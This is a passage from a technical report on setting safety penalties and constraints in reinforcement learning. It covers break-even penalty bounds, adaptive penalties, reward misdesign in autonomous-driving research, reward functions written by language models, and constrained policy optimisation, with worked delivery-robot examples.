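With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, T = 10 and V_low = 0, this gives 12.7. That is higher than the 10.6 from the bound of Thomas and colleagues because it also counts the step that takes the agent out of the viability kernel and any reward it earns at the moment of failure. Unlike the Minmax formula, this one lowers the penalty when the agent has a good safe alternative. If even the worst-placed agent can safely earn 5 points, the penalty only has to exceed 7.2, and if it can safely earn more than about 11.5, no penalty is necessary. The designer usually cannot calculate V_low exactly, since that would mean solving the task, but may be able to give a cautious estimate.

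The condition on T excludes some common mathematical models. Suppose a motor is holding up a heavy pole that leans to one side. At one angle the motor can only just support the pole, and beyond it the pole must fall. A pole that starts just past that angle falls very slowly at first, and the closer it starts, the longer it takes to fall, so no fixed T is long enough for every starting point. Discounting can then make the penalty for the fall arbitrarily small. Massiani and colleagues point out that such endlessly delayed failures often do not match observations of real machines, so a designer can sometimes justify a limit on T on practical grounds.

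If the agent can keep earning rewards after a failure, a finite penalty is still enough, but it must be larger to cancel those rewards. For example, the break-even penalty is 12 instead of 2 when the delivery robot can drive on after a collision.

Under these conditions, making the penalty larger than necessary does not change the optimal policy. A safe agent never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whether P is 20 or 20 million. When every policy carries some risk, however, a larger penalty can change which policy is optimal. A robot working near people might have a 0.1% chance of a collision on one route and a 0.09% chance on another that takes three times as long. If the designer raises P far enough, the robot switches to the slower route.

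*Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, by Fan, Zhang and colleagues, presents a method called MaxSafe that has the effect of an unlimited penalty without using an enormous number. MaxSafe first minimises the probability of an unsafe event, then chooses the policy with the highest return among the safest ones. It learns a mask that rules out actions incompatible with the lowest risk. The designer no longer has to choose the penalty P, but the method will give up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk.

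A penalty also cannot reliably produce a chosen level of risk above zero. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one safe action that earns nothing and one that earns a reward but leads to failure. The designer allows the agent to take the failing action 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions have the same value, so every mixture of them is optimal and the algorithm may settle on any, including one that always fails. The delivery robot has the same problem at P = 2, so no penalty can reliably make it take the short route on exactly half its deliveries.

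### Penalties that stop the agent from trying

An untrained agent has accidents because it does not yet know how to avoid them. If the penalty is large, the agent may learn to stay where it is before it learns anything better.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of R = 10 for delivering a parcel and a penalty P for hitting someone. Early in training, when it sets off, it delivers the parcel in 10% of episodes and hits someone in another 10%. Ignoring step costs, setting off returns 1 − 0.1P on average and standing still returns 0, so setting off is better only if P is below 10. But if the short route carries a 0.5% risk of hitting someone, P must exceed 110 before a trained robot chooses the safe route. No fixed penalty meets both conditions. With P = 5, the robot learns to deliver by the risky route. With P = 120, it may learn to stay at the depot, although delivering by the safe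 route would return 9.

Standing still can also prevent the agent from correcting the mistake, because a robot that never leaves the depot gets no evidence that it could have learned to drive safely. One remedy is to start with a small penalty and increase it as the robot improves. In the driving reward described earlier, Jaeger and colleagues deliberately made the collision penalty small enough that an untrained car still gains by setting off.

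Thomas and colleagues measured the trade-off by fixing C at different values by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer safety violations but slower progress on the task. The chain-walk experiments in *ROSARL* also show that small penalties can produce unsafe policies and large ones can lengthen training.

Massiani and colleagues also expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though larger ones are harmless in their theory. They compare this to a well-known problem in numerical optimisation, where very large penalties make a problem hard to solve accurately. Augmented Lagrangian methods avoid this by repeatedly adjusting a moderate penalty.

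### Rare, very large numbers

An agent learns the value of a route by averaging the rewards it receives there. A large, rare penalty makes that average noisier, but it does not always make danger harder to learn. With R = 10 and a 5% risk, raising the penalty P from 5 to 1,000 increases the difference in average reward between the safe and short routes by a much larger factor than it increases the noise, so the robot needs fewer trips to tell them apart.

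The noise makes it harder to learn everything else. Suppose two routes both carry an unavoidable collision risk of 0.1%, and one is six steps shorter, which saves 0.6 points. The table shows roughly how many trips the robot needs on a route before the typical error in its average is as small as that saving.

| Safety penalty | Trips needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,800 |
| 100,000 | 28 million |

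Increasing the penalty a hundredfold requires up to ten thousand times as many trips to estimate a route's average equally precisely. With P = 100,000, a single collision in the first thousand trips lowers the route's measured average by at least 100 points. The robot may then abandon a route that is actually slightly better, or stop moving altogether.

Large penalties also make the value function harder for a neural network to learn. In the theory of Massiani and colleagues, once the penalty is large enough, raising it further lowers the value of irrecoverable states but doesn't change the value of viable ones. A viable state and an irrecoverable state can be almost identical, such as a car that can just stop in time and one that is half a metre too close. The network therefore has to learn a sharp drop in value between them, and a larger penalty makes the drop deeper. A network that smooths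 the drop will either give some safe states very low values or make some irrecoverable states look safe. As described earlier, large targets also cause disproportionately large corrections to the network, and clipping the rewards to prevent this can remove most of the penalty.

### Letting the program choose the penalty

One way to avoid both extremes is to estimate the penalty during training. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the penalty for an unsafe event to the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far for any state. This rule adds no settings to adjust and works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates values. In the paper's experiments, agents using the rule learned safe policies for simulated robots with complex movements.

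The rule adapts to the scale of the rewards, which is an advantage over a fixed penalty. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the estimated values and the penalty also grow by a factor of 10. But the penalty may be too small when the agent's choice barely changes the probability of harm, because the difference in values reflects only how much reward is at stake. In the delivery robot example, if the value estimates start at 0 and the highest eventually reaches 9.9, one step from the end of the safe route, the penalty is 9.9. That is enough for the original 5% risk, where P has to exceed 2. At a risk of 0.5%, P has to exceed 110, and the rule reaches that only if some estimates become strongly negative.

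The penalty could also become too large. Suppose the robot sometimes enters a state where every action causes a collision on the next step. With a penalty of 9.9, that state is worth −9.9, so the difference becomes 19.8. The program then raises the penalty to 19.8, the state's value falls to −19.8 and the difference becomes 29.7. Without a limit, the penalty would keep growing until the robot learned to avoid that state.

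The group's earlier experiments used a related estimate. In one, an agent started beside lava on a grid and had to reach a goal. With some probability, the environment replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. Without this randomness, a relatively small learned penalty was enough for the agent to avoid the lava consistently. As the probability of a random move rose towards 0.5, the program learned a larger penalty and the agent took longer, safer routes. The agent still fell in more often, because it started next to the lava and could not always control its first moves. In a simpler three-dimensional task where a robot had to get past a pillar, the amount of randomness made little difference to the robot's failure rate or return.

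### Harm that the agent has to experience

A penalty has no effect on an ordinary learning algorithm until the agent receives it, just as a goal reward has no effect before the first success. If a short route has a 0.5% risk of a collision per trip, the robot has about a 37% chance of making its first 200 trips without hitting anyone. Until the first collision, the short route returns 9.6 in the robot's experience and the safe route returns 9.0, so it will prefer the short route whether the penalty is 110 or 110 million. The robot would have to hit several people to estimate a risk this small with any accuracy.

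Designers can let these collisions happen in a simulator, if they have one that represents people well enough. They can also use a separate program, called a safety filter, to block dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. With the learned model of Thomas and colleagues, described earlier, most of the agent's accidents happen in the model's predictions instead of the real world.

The SMBPO program first collects data with random actions. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and retrains them regularly on all the data collected so far. It uses these networks to predict sequences of states, each starting from a state the robot has actually visited, and applies the penalty if a sequence reaches an unsafe state. When it updates the policy, 90% of the examples come from predicted sequences and 10% from real data.

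SMBPO also calculates C from the bound, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, so the designer does not have to choose a penalty by hand. If a robot had earned between −1 and 3 points per step, for example, C would be 4/0.904 − 3 = 1.42, equivalent to a single penalty of about 142. However, one unusually high or low reward can change C.

A model that is wrong about the danger could lead the agent into it. The theory therefore uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and it estimates each action's value from the worst state in the set. If the set always contains the true next state, this estimate is never too high. The agent then chooses a safe action whenever some action has an estimate of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the worst possible return for staying safe. In unfamiliar places, the set may be so wide that no action's estimate reaches this threshold, and the guarantee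 then does not apply.

In practice, Thomas and colleagues averaged over the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst one, because the worst-case version was too cautious and appeared to hinder exploration. Averaging worked better, but the proof no longer applies to the program they ran. They also found that simulating 10 steps ahead worked slightly better than 5.

### Forgetting the danger

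An agent that has learned to avoid harm may start causing it again. Many algorithms learn from a replay buffer and discard the oldest records when it is full. Suppose the delivery robot's buffer holds a million steps and each delivery takes 10 steps. After 100,000 deliveries without a collision, the buffer contains no collisions.

This would not matter with a table of values, because the low value of the risky action would stay unchanged until the robot tried it again. But a neural network uses the same weights for many states, so as it learns from successful deliveries, its estimate for the risky action can drift upwards, with no recent collisions to lower it. Eventually the estimate is high enough that the robot takes the short route and has another accident, and the cycle repeats. A larger penalty does not prevent this, because a robot that avoids collisions is no longer learning from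 the penalty.

Zachary Lipton and colleagues described this problem in 2016 and called it a "Sisyphean curse", after the figure in Greek myth who has to roll the same boulder uphill for ever. Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to predict F, the probability that the agent will reach a catastrophic state within a fixed number of steps. The program then uses

reward + γ × (highest estimated value in the next state) − λF

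as the target for its value estimates, where λ sets the strength of the fear. Because the second network learns from stored examples of danger, it can go on lowering the value of risky actions after collisions have disappeared from ordinary experience.

Intrinsic fear also gives the agent feedback before any harm occurs, but it changes the task. A safe route might take the robot past danger for five steps, with F at 0.1 at each step. If λ is 2, the robot loses 1 point even though no accident follows, which could make it choose a worse route. A potential-based shaping reward would return the lost points when the robot moved away from the danger, but intrinsic fear does not.

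SMBPO may be less prone to forgetting because it trains its model on all the data collected so far. As long as the model still predicts falls correctly, the agent can keep learning from simulated ones.

### Comparisons with constrained methods

Constrained methods give the agent a limit on harm instead of a fixed penalty for it. Several of the same studies compared the two approaches.

Thomas and colleagues ran SMBPO and four other safety methods, most of which used some form of constraint, five times each on the simulated robots Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. A violation meant the head touching the ground for Cheetah and a fall for the others. SMBPO had far fewer violations, but this does not show that penalties are better than constraints, because the other four methods did not learn a model and so had to learn about violations from real experience. A fairer test of the penalty compares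 SMBPO with the same model-based program with C set to 0, which had more violations.

The experiments also show that the best hand-tuned safety weight could vary widely between tasks. For Lagrangian relaxation, one of the constrained methods, the researchers tried weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the best was 1,000 on Hopper and Cheetah but 1 on Ant and Humanoid. SMBPO needed little tuning because it calculated its penalty from the observed rewards, but a single run could take 72 hours on one GPU.

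Nangue Tasse and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Their main test compared four algorithms: TRPO, a standard method that doesn't treat safety specially; TRPO with a learned Minmax penalty; and two constrained methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, with the permitted cost set to 0. The agents without the Minmax penalty earned high returns but kept failing relatively often. Their episodes were short, which suggests that they rushed for reward and often crashed. The Minmax agent failed much less often and still learned to reach the goal. Its return was lower, partly because the task also rewarded movement towards the goal, and a detour around a hazard earns less of that reward.

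This test favours a penalty in some respects. Each unsafe event ended the episode, which is the only case the Minmax theory covers. Researchers usually evaluate constrained methods, however, by adding up costs over an episode that continues after an unsafe event. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that such evaluations often permit a total cost as high as 25, so a method can do well on them without learning to avoid harm altogether. A limit of 0 is harder to meet, and may be impossible in a random environment.

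Massiani and colleagues cite another benchmark, on Safety Gym, in which penalty methods found policies that stayed within the limits and outperformed constrained algorithms such as CPO. These results from simulated tasks suggest that a well-chosen penalty can compete with a constraint when the aim is to avoid failure entirely.

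## What the chosen numbers say about acceptable risk

With any finite safety penalty, some amount of progress outweighs an accident. A collision costs the delivery robot the penalty P and the goal reward R it would have earned, and every step it saves is worth c. One collision is therefore worth

(R + P)/c

steps saved. With R = 10, P = 50 and c = 0.1, that is 600 steps. If each step takes a second, hitting a person counts for as much as ten minutes of delay.

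This rate changes the robot's behaviour only if some route saves more steps per collision than the rate. The short route saves 6 steps at a 5% risk, or 120 steps per collision, so the safe route is better. If roadworks lengthened the safe route from 10 steps to 35, the short route would save 620 steps per collision and the optimal policy would take it. Raising P to 50,000 increases the rate to about 500,000 steps, or nearly six days, per collision. The designer has to choose some rate, because a robot that accepted any delay to avoid any risk would never leave the depot.

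### The indifference point

A designer can also ask how dangerous the robot would have to be before staying at the depot was the better choice. The indifference point is the accident rate at which acting and staying put have the same expected return. Suppose that staying put returns 0. With P = 50, a successful trip by the short route returns 9.6 and a collision returns −50.4. If p is the probability of success, the two choices are equal when

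9.6p − 50.4(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.84. With these rewards, sending out the robot is better than keeping it at the depot even if it hits someone on 15% of its trips. To lower the break-even rate to one collision in a million trips, the designer would need a penalty of about 9.6 million.

The same calculation works for any task in which doing nothing is better than failure but worse than success. Under a standard axiom of utility theory, a rational person also has an indifference point for three such outcomes, so the designer can compare that point with the calculated one.

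### Nine reward functions for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues made this comparison for published research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added six from respected driving-research venues, for 19 in total. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and asked the papers' authors for missing details. In one of the ten tasks a collision appeared to be impossible, which left nine reward functions.

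For each one, they estimated the return of three drives. In one the car drives well until it crashes halfway, in another it stays parked, and in the third it arrives. They left out discounting and assumed a 1 km route where a paper did not give enough information to estimate the length. The table shows four of the nine.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
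| Town driving | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Knox and colleagues assume that everyone involved would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash. Yet seven of the nine reward functions, including those for the roundabout and town tasks, give the crash a higher return than staying parked. In the roundabout task, the car earns points equal to its speed in metres per second every tenth of a second and loses 10 points for a collision. At 5 metres per second, it earns 10 points in about two tenths of a second. In the town task, the car earns a point for each metre of progress, and the most severe collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car earns by moving 0.02 millimetres.

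Under these rewards, a car that can arrive safely should do so, because arriving returns about twice as much as crashing halfway. But a car that cannot drive safely still does better by setting off than by staying put.

The other two reward functions, for the intersection and the crowd, put the three drives in the right order, so each has an indifference point. Knox and colleagues converted it into a distance:

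km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route in km.

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. At the intersection, p is 0.835, which means about five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving is as good as waiting if the car crashes once every 110 metres or so.

The crowd task comes from a system called LeTS-Drive, whose penalty grows with the square of the speed at impact. Its indifference point is about 25 successful trips of 40 metres per crash, or 1.02 km per collision, which made it the most cautious of the nine. (The paper prints the crash return as −515.71, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and only that value fits the 1.02 km.)

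Knox and colleagues used police-reported collisions in the United States for human reference points. Drivers aged 50 to 60 cover the greatest distance per collision and drivers aged 16 and 17 the least. To estimate the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, they multiplied the teenagers' collision rate by 37, a published estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 raises it. The law allows sober teenagers to drive and forbids drunk driving, so the teenagers' two rates give very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts.

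Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers before staying parked became the better choice. By that ratio, the drunk teenagers would drive roughly 2,000 km per collision and the sober ones roughly 75,000. The designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 to nearly 7 million to require 75,000 km per collision at the intersection.

The factor of 2,000 is less secure than the finding about the seven reward functions. Police reports leave out many minor bumps, whereas LeTS-Drive counted any contact with a pedestrian or obstacle, and its car averaged less than 5 km/h. The factor also depends on the −120 penalty for two minutes of waiting while parked. Without that penalty, no accident rate would be low enough to justify driving, because even a successful trip has a return of −31.4. The intersection result is less sensitive to this choice,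 since not penalizing waiting would only raise its break-even distance from 110 to about 260 metres. The seven failures do not depend on it, because in each of them the crash has a large positive return.

### Eight checks for a reward function

Comparing outcomes and comparing indifference points are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose.

| Question | Answer for the driving papers |
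|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping that might change the best policy? | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Does it put outcomes in a different order from people? | 7 of 9 put a crash above staying parked |
| Does it allow more risk than people accept? | the other 2 allow far more |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | no disasters, but one racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
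| Does it leave out something that matters? | no count; a reward for progress alone would permit violent acceleration |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | no count; separate penalties for collisions and repairs would both count damage to the car |
| Did the designers adjust it until the agent behaved well? | yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Does the publication leave out part of the task? | 9 of 10 left out details |

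A failure on any of the first four questions shows a fault in the reward function, and a failure on any of the last four is a warning. To test for a loophole, the designer takes a drive with some undesirable behaviour, removes that behaviour with as few changes as possible, and calculates both returns. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour. Comparing outcomes and indifference points is even easier, because it takes only arithmetic and the designer can do it before training.

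Knox and colleagues object to weights that nobody has compared with the risks people accept, not to trade-offs as such. A reward that counts fuel costs could in principle discourage a car from accelerating out of the way of a collision. With the right weights, this would almost never happen, because avoiding a collision is worth so much more than the fuel.

### Starting with a weak penalty and raising it

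Designers have a practical reason to choose weak penalties, since a realistic one can keep an unskilled agent from ever setting off. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Otherwise, they suggest defining the task's reward with a realistic collision penalty, but giving collisions a small weight early in training and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

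The delivery robot example shows how far the weight would have to rise. If we ignore step costs, a robot with R = 10 gains by setting off only if P is less than 10 times its number of successful deliveries per collision.

| Successful deliveries per collision | Highest penalty at which the robot still sets off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million |

If the designer will accept one collision in a million deliveries, the penalty has to grow about a millionfold, and the robot has to become safe enough for each increase before it happens. Lower collision rates also take more deliveries to verify. To be 95% confident that the robot hits someone less than once in 100,000 deliveries, the designer needs about 300,000 deliveries in a row without a collision. This training should happen in a simulator because the penalty for early accidents is deliberately small.

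Knox and colleagues point out that a temporary change to the weight does not affect which policy is best once the true weight is in place. The robot may still fail to find that policy, because while P is below 2 it practises the short route, and it must then stop taking a route that has always been rewarded. Results with similar schedules are mixed. The four-legged robot trained with constraints as terminations learned well as its limits became stricter, but agents playing *Montezuma's Revenge* lost their skill when their exploration bonus faded out. Knox and colleagues leave a test of learning under realistic penalties to future work.

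The proposal has one clear advantage over a penalty that stays weak, because if the robot does not set off at the full penalty, the designer learns that the robot has not reached the required standard of safety.

### How designers choose the weights

In all eight driving papers whose authors described their methods, the designers added up several terms and adjusted the terms or their weights until the car drove acceptably. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a collision penalty set by hand is often hard to interpret.

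Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people design rewards for the creature from the start of this report that needs both food and water. The participants came from four American research universities and included 17 doctoral students, 7 advanced undergraduates and a postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour and was paid $40, plus $10 for producing one of the ten best agents.

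The creature's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings. They could have used the score as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one chose something else, and on average they tried about four reward functions each.

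About half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study submitted rewards whose best policy did the task badly when the food and water were far apart. Booth and colleagues also checked whether participants had fitted their rewards to one algorithm, by retraining agents with every reward function that a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice was valid in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded one that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. With DDQN, a variant of DQN, one participant's discarded reward function kept the creature fed for an average of 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the one they submitted.

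The 68% figure depends partly on the definition of overfitting, which counted a participant if any discarded reward did better with any of the three algorithms. In a larger and more informative computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by the creature's score, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. The correlations between rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When they compared rankings of 107 reward functions across four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Random variation between training runs lowers such correlations, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher. But some differences were too large to be chance. One reward function kept the creature fed for 46 steps per episode with DDQN and almost none with another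 algorithm, A2C. Thirty further runs confirmed this gap, although it was smaller.

The study covers one small task without a safety penalty, but its result is relevant to penalties too. Suppose one team finds that its robot stays still when the collision penalty P is 100, so it lowers P to 20. A second team copies the reward but uses a better algorithm, which could have learned at P = 100. Its robot is then trained with a penalty chosen to suit the first team's weaker algorithm, and neither team has judged whether 20 is an acceptable penalty for a collision.

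A designer can instead start from the acceptable risk and work back to the weights. Knox suggests choosing the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, making the reward a weighted sum of them, and adjusting the weights until the reward ranks gambles between outcomes as people would. He presents this as a sketch because the field has no established best practice.

Money can provide a common unit for collisions and time. Knox and colleagues point out that governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. Suppose an hour of the delivery robot's time is worth $20 and one collision in a hundred is fatal. Counting deaths alone, a collision costs $116,000, which is the value of 5,800 hours of the robot's time. With one-second steps and c = 0.1, the penalty should be about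 2.1 million. The penalty of 50 at the start of this section is equivalent to pricing a collision at $3.33.

Other outcomes are harder to put a number on. Breaking traffic law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, with no obvious way to convert between them, and it leaves other people worse off. Choosing a number also doesn't settle whose interests should count, since the customer gains from a faster delivery while pedestrians bear the risk.

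### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulator, and asked it to write the reward function as a program. Their system generated 16 candidates at a time and trained an agent with each. It then gave GPT-4 the best candidate, with a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and asked for improvements. The system ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, generating 400 reward functions per task.

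According to the abstract, Eureka beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. That figure seems to include ties, because the detailed results list 24 tasks (83%) on which Eureka did better than the human rewards or about as well. The researchers used training settings that earlier work had tuned for the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage.

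Eureka chooses between candidate rewards using a task score that people supply, such as whether a robot hand succeeded in turning a cup, so a reward with a safety penalty has no advantage unless the penalty also raises that score. People can add written feedback between rounds, which Ma and colleagues present as a way to make the rewards safer, but this requires someone to notice the danger.

Some of the researchers met the same problem when they moved to real robots. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, explain that a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to select rewards without safety terms. If those terms are added afterwards, someone must choose their weights, and too large a weight can make the robot overcautious. They instead told the language model from the start to consider terms for stability and smooth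 movement, and let it balance them against the other terms. A real four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster and 20% further than one trained with a human-designed configuration. The system also chose how to vary the simulated physics, so the gain is not due to the reward alone.

Those safety terms mainly protect the robot. DrEureka still picks the reward by its task score in simulation, so a candidate that ignored the safety instruction could be chosen.

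The approach has since spread to other settings. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) applies it to control problems and cites a system that writes rewards for *Minecraft*. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), which discusses teams of agents, warns that language models can write rewards that look plausible but encourage dangerous behaviour. It proposes further research on checking each reward with a second language model or a formal verification program, restricting rewards to safe templates, and requiring human approval where safety is critical. It considers existing checks by language models too weak for safety-critical uses.

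None of these proposals specifies how much risk a generated reward should allow. Because the reward is already a program, a designer can check how much it does allow before training an agent. The designer can run it on a recorded crash, a successful trip and a robot standing still, then use the results to calculate the indifference point, or break-even accident rate.

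## Writing safety as a constraint instead of a penalty

To choose a safety penalty that keeps risk at an acceptable level, a designer has to know how much reward the agent could gain by taking the risk. The designer can avoid this step by setting a limit on expected harm directly. The program then counts harm separately from reward and searches for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limit.

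The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary Markov decision process and gives each one a limit. With a single cost, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. (Cost here means harm. The step cost c is still part of the reward.)

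Suppose the delivery robot has R = 10, c = 0.1 and no safety penalty, though a collision still ends the episode. The short route returns 9.1 with a 5% risk of a collision, and the safe route returns 9.0 with no risk. The designer gives each collision a cost of 1 and sets d to 0.01, so the robot may hit someone on at most 1% of its trips. Always taking the short route would break this limit, but the robot can choose its route at random. If it takes the short route on a fraction q of its trips, then

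return = 9.0 + 0.1q and collision rate = 0.05q.

The return rises with q, so the best policy uses the largest q the limit allows, 0.2. The robot then takes the short route on one trip in five, hits someone on 1% of its trips and earns 9.02 on average. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained one may not.

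### Adjusting the price of harm

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. The program subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of cost, where λ, the multiplier, works like a safety penalty that changes during training. After each batch of trips, the program sets

new λ = λ + α × (measured cost − limit),

or zero if the result is negative. The step size α controls how fast λ changes. The price of a collision therefore rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it.

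Suppose α is 10 and λ starts at 0. The robot takes the short route, exceeds the limit by 4 percentage points, and λ rises by 0.4 at each update. After five updates λ is 2, and both routes return 9.0. One more rise makes the safe route better, so the robot switches to it. The robot is then 1 percentage point below the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 at each update, and four updates cancel the rise. In the long run, the robot uses the short route for one batch in five, and λ stays close to 2, the break-even penalty.

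No fixed penalty can reliably achieve this 1% rate, because the robot always takes the short route if the penalty is below 2 and never takes it if the penalty is above 2. With the multiplier, each policy in the cycle above still has a collision rate of either 5% or 0%, and only the average is 1%. A designer who keeps the last policy from training might therefore deploy one that always takes the short route. Choosing at random among policies saved during training would avoid this.

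λ also measures how much the best return rises as the limit is loosened. If the designer raises the limit from 1% to 2%, the best return rises from 9.02 to 9.04, a gain of 2 points per unit of collision probability. The next table covers three versions of the task under the same 1% limit.

| Task | Safe route | Short route | Multiplier | Best return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 2 | 9.02 |
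| c = 1 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 110 | 1.10 |
| c = 0.1, deadline of 8 steps | −0.8 | 9.1 | 198 | 1.18 |

A fixed penalty of 5 is more than enough for the first task but would lead to a 5% collision rate in the other two. With a constraint, the designer can keep the same limit and let the program find the new penalty. Packt Hub, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's description of this advantage: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs".

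### Constrained policy optimisation

For a small task with known probabilities, linear programming can find the best constrained policy exactly, but it is impractical for a neural network controlling a robot. The Lagrangian method works with neural networks. However, Achiam and colleagues point out that it guarantees a policy within the limit only once training has converged. They proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep the agent within the limit or close to it throughout training.

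At each update, CPO collects experience with the current policy and uses it to predict the return and cost of slightly different policies. It then selects the policy with the highest predicted return among those that are similar to the current one and have a predicted cost within the limit. The new policy must be similar because the predictions become unreliable for very different behaviour. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch each time. If no similar policy meets the limit, it ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

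Achiam and colleagues proved that the expected cost after an exact update of this kind is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the largest allowed difference between the old and new policies. The quantity ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the cost could exceed the limit by up to 1,400ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. The practical program also uses approximations that the proof does not cover.

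The researchers tested CPO on simulated agents, including a four-legged robot called Ant and a humanoid. In one task, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost near the limit in every test. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit eventually, but Ant's cost rose sharply when the robot learned to run, after about 350 updates, because the multiplier could not increase fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

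The results depended heavily on the size of the fixed penalty. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the Ant earned a high reward but ignored the boundary. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. Any acceptable penalty lay between the two, and a designer would have had to train the agent repeatedly to find it.

In most tests, the researchers created a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. CPO came close to meeting the original limit even without this margin.

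### Safety Gym and later methods

In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard approach to safety during training. They expected more agents to learn in the real world, because interactions between people and machines are hard to simulate, and argued that such agents should never injure anyone while exploring. To compare methods, they created the Safety Gym tasks mentioned earlier, which OpenAI released in November 2019. The 18 tasks also include pressing buttons and pushing boxes.

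Safety Gym reports cost separately from reward, so violations remain visible even when the return is high. When Ray and colleagues tested algorithms on Safety Gym, they found that CPO kept to the limits less reliably than simple Lagrangian methods, so the advantage CPO showed in 2017 did not carry over to these harder tasks. Other researchers have since reported penalty methods that beat CPO on Safety Gym, as an earlier section described.

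Several later methods limit more than the average cost. Suppose one delivery robot does 1 unit of damage on every trip, while another does 100 units on one trip in a hundred and none on the rest. Both average 1 unit per trip, so a limit on average cost treats them alike. *TRC* (2023) instead limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5% of trips, the first robot averages 1 unit of damage and the second averages 20.

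*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO. The inequality in its name bounds the probability that a quantity X is at least a above its mean μ, using only its variance σ²:

P(X ≥ μ + a) ≤ σ²/(σ² + a²).

For example, a robot with an independent 1% collision risk on each of 1,000 trips averages 10 collisions, with a variance of 9.9. By the inequality, the probability of 20 or more collisions is at most 9%. The true probability is about 0.3%, so a limit based on the inequality is cautious, but it holds for any distribution with that mean and variance.

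By 2025 and 2026, constraints were common in research on legged robots, though often in a looser form, such as the constraints as terminations described earlier. *Constraints as Rewards*, the 2025 paper on a robot with wheels on its legs, expresses the whole task as constraints and balances them with the Lagrangian method, so nobody has to adjust the weights by hand.

### What a limit does not control

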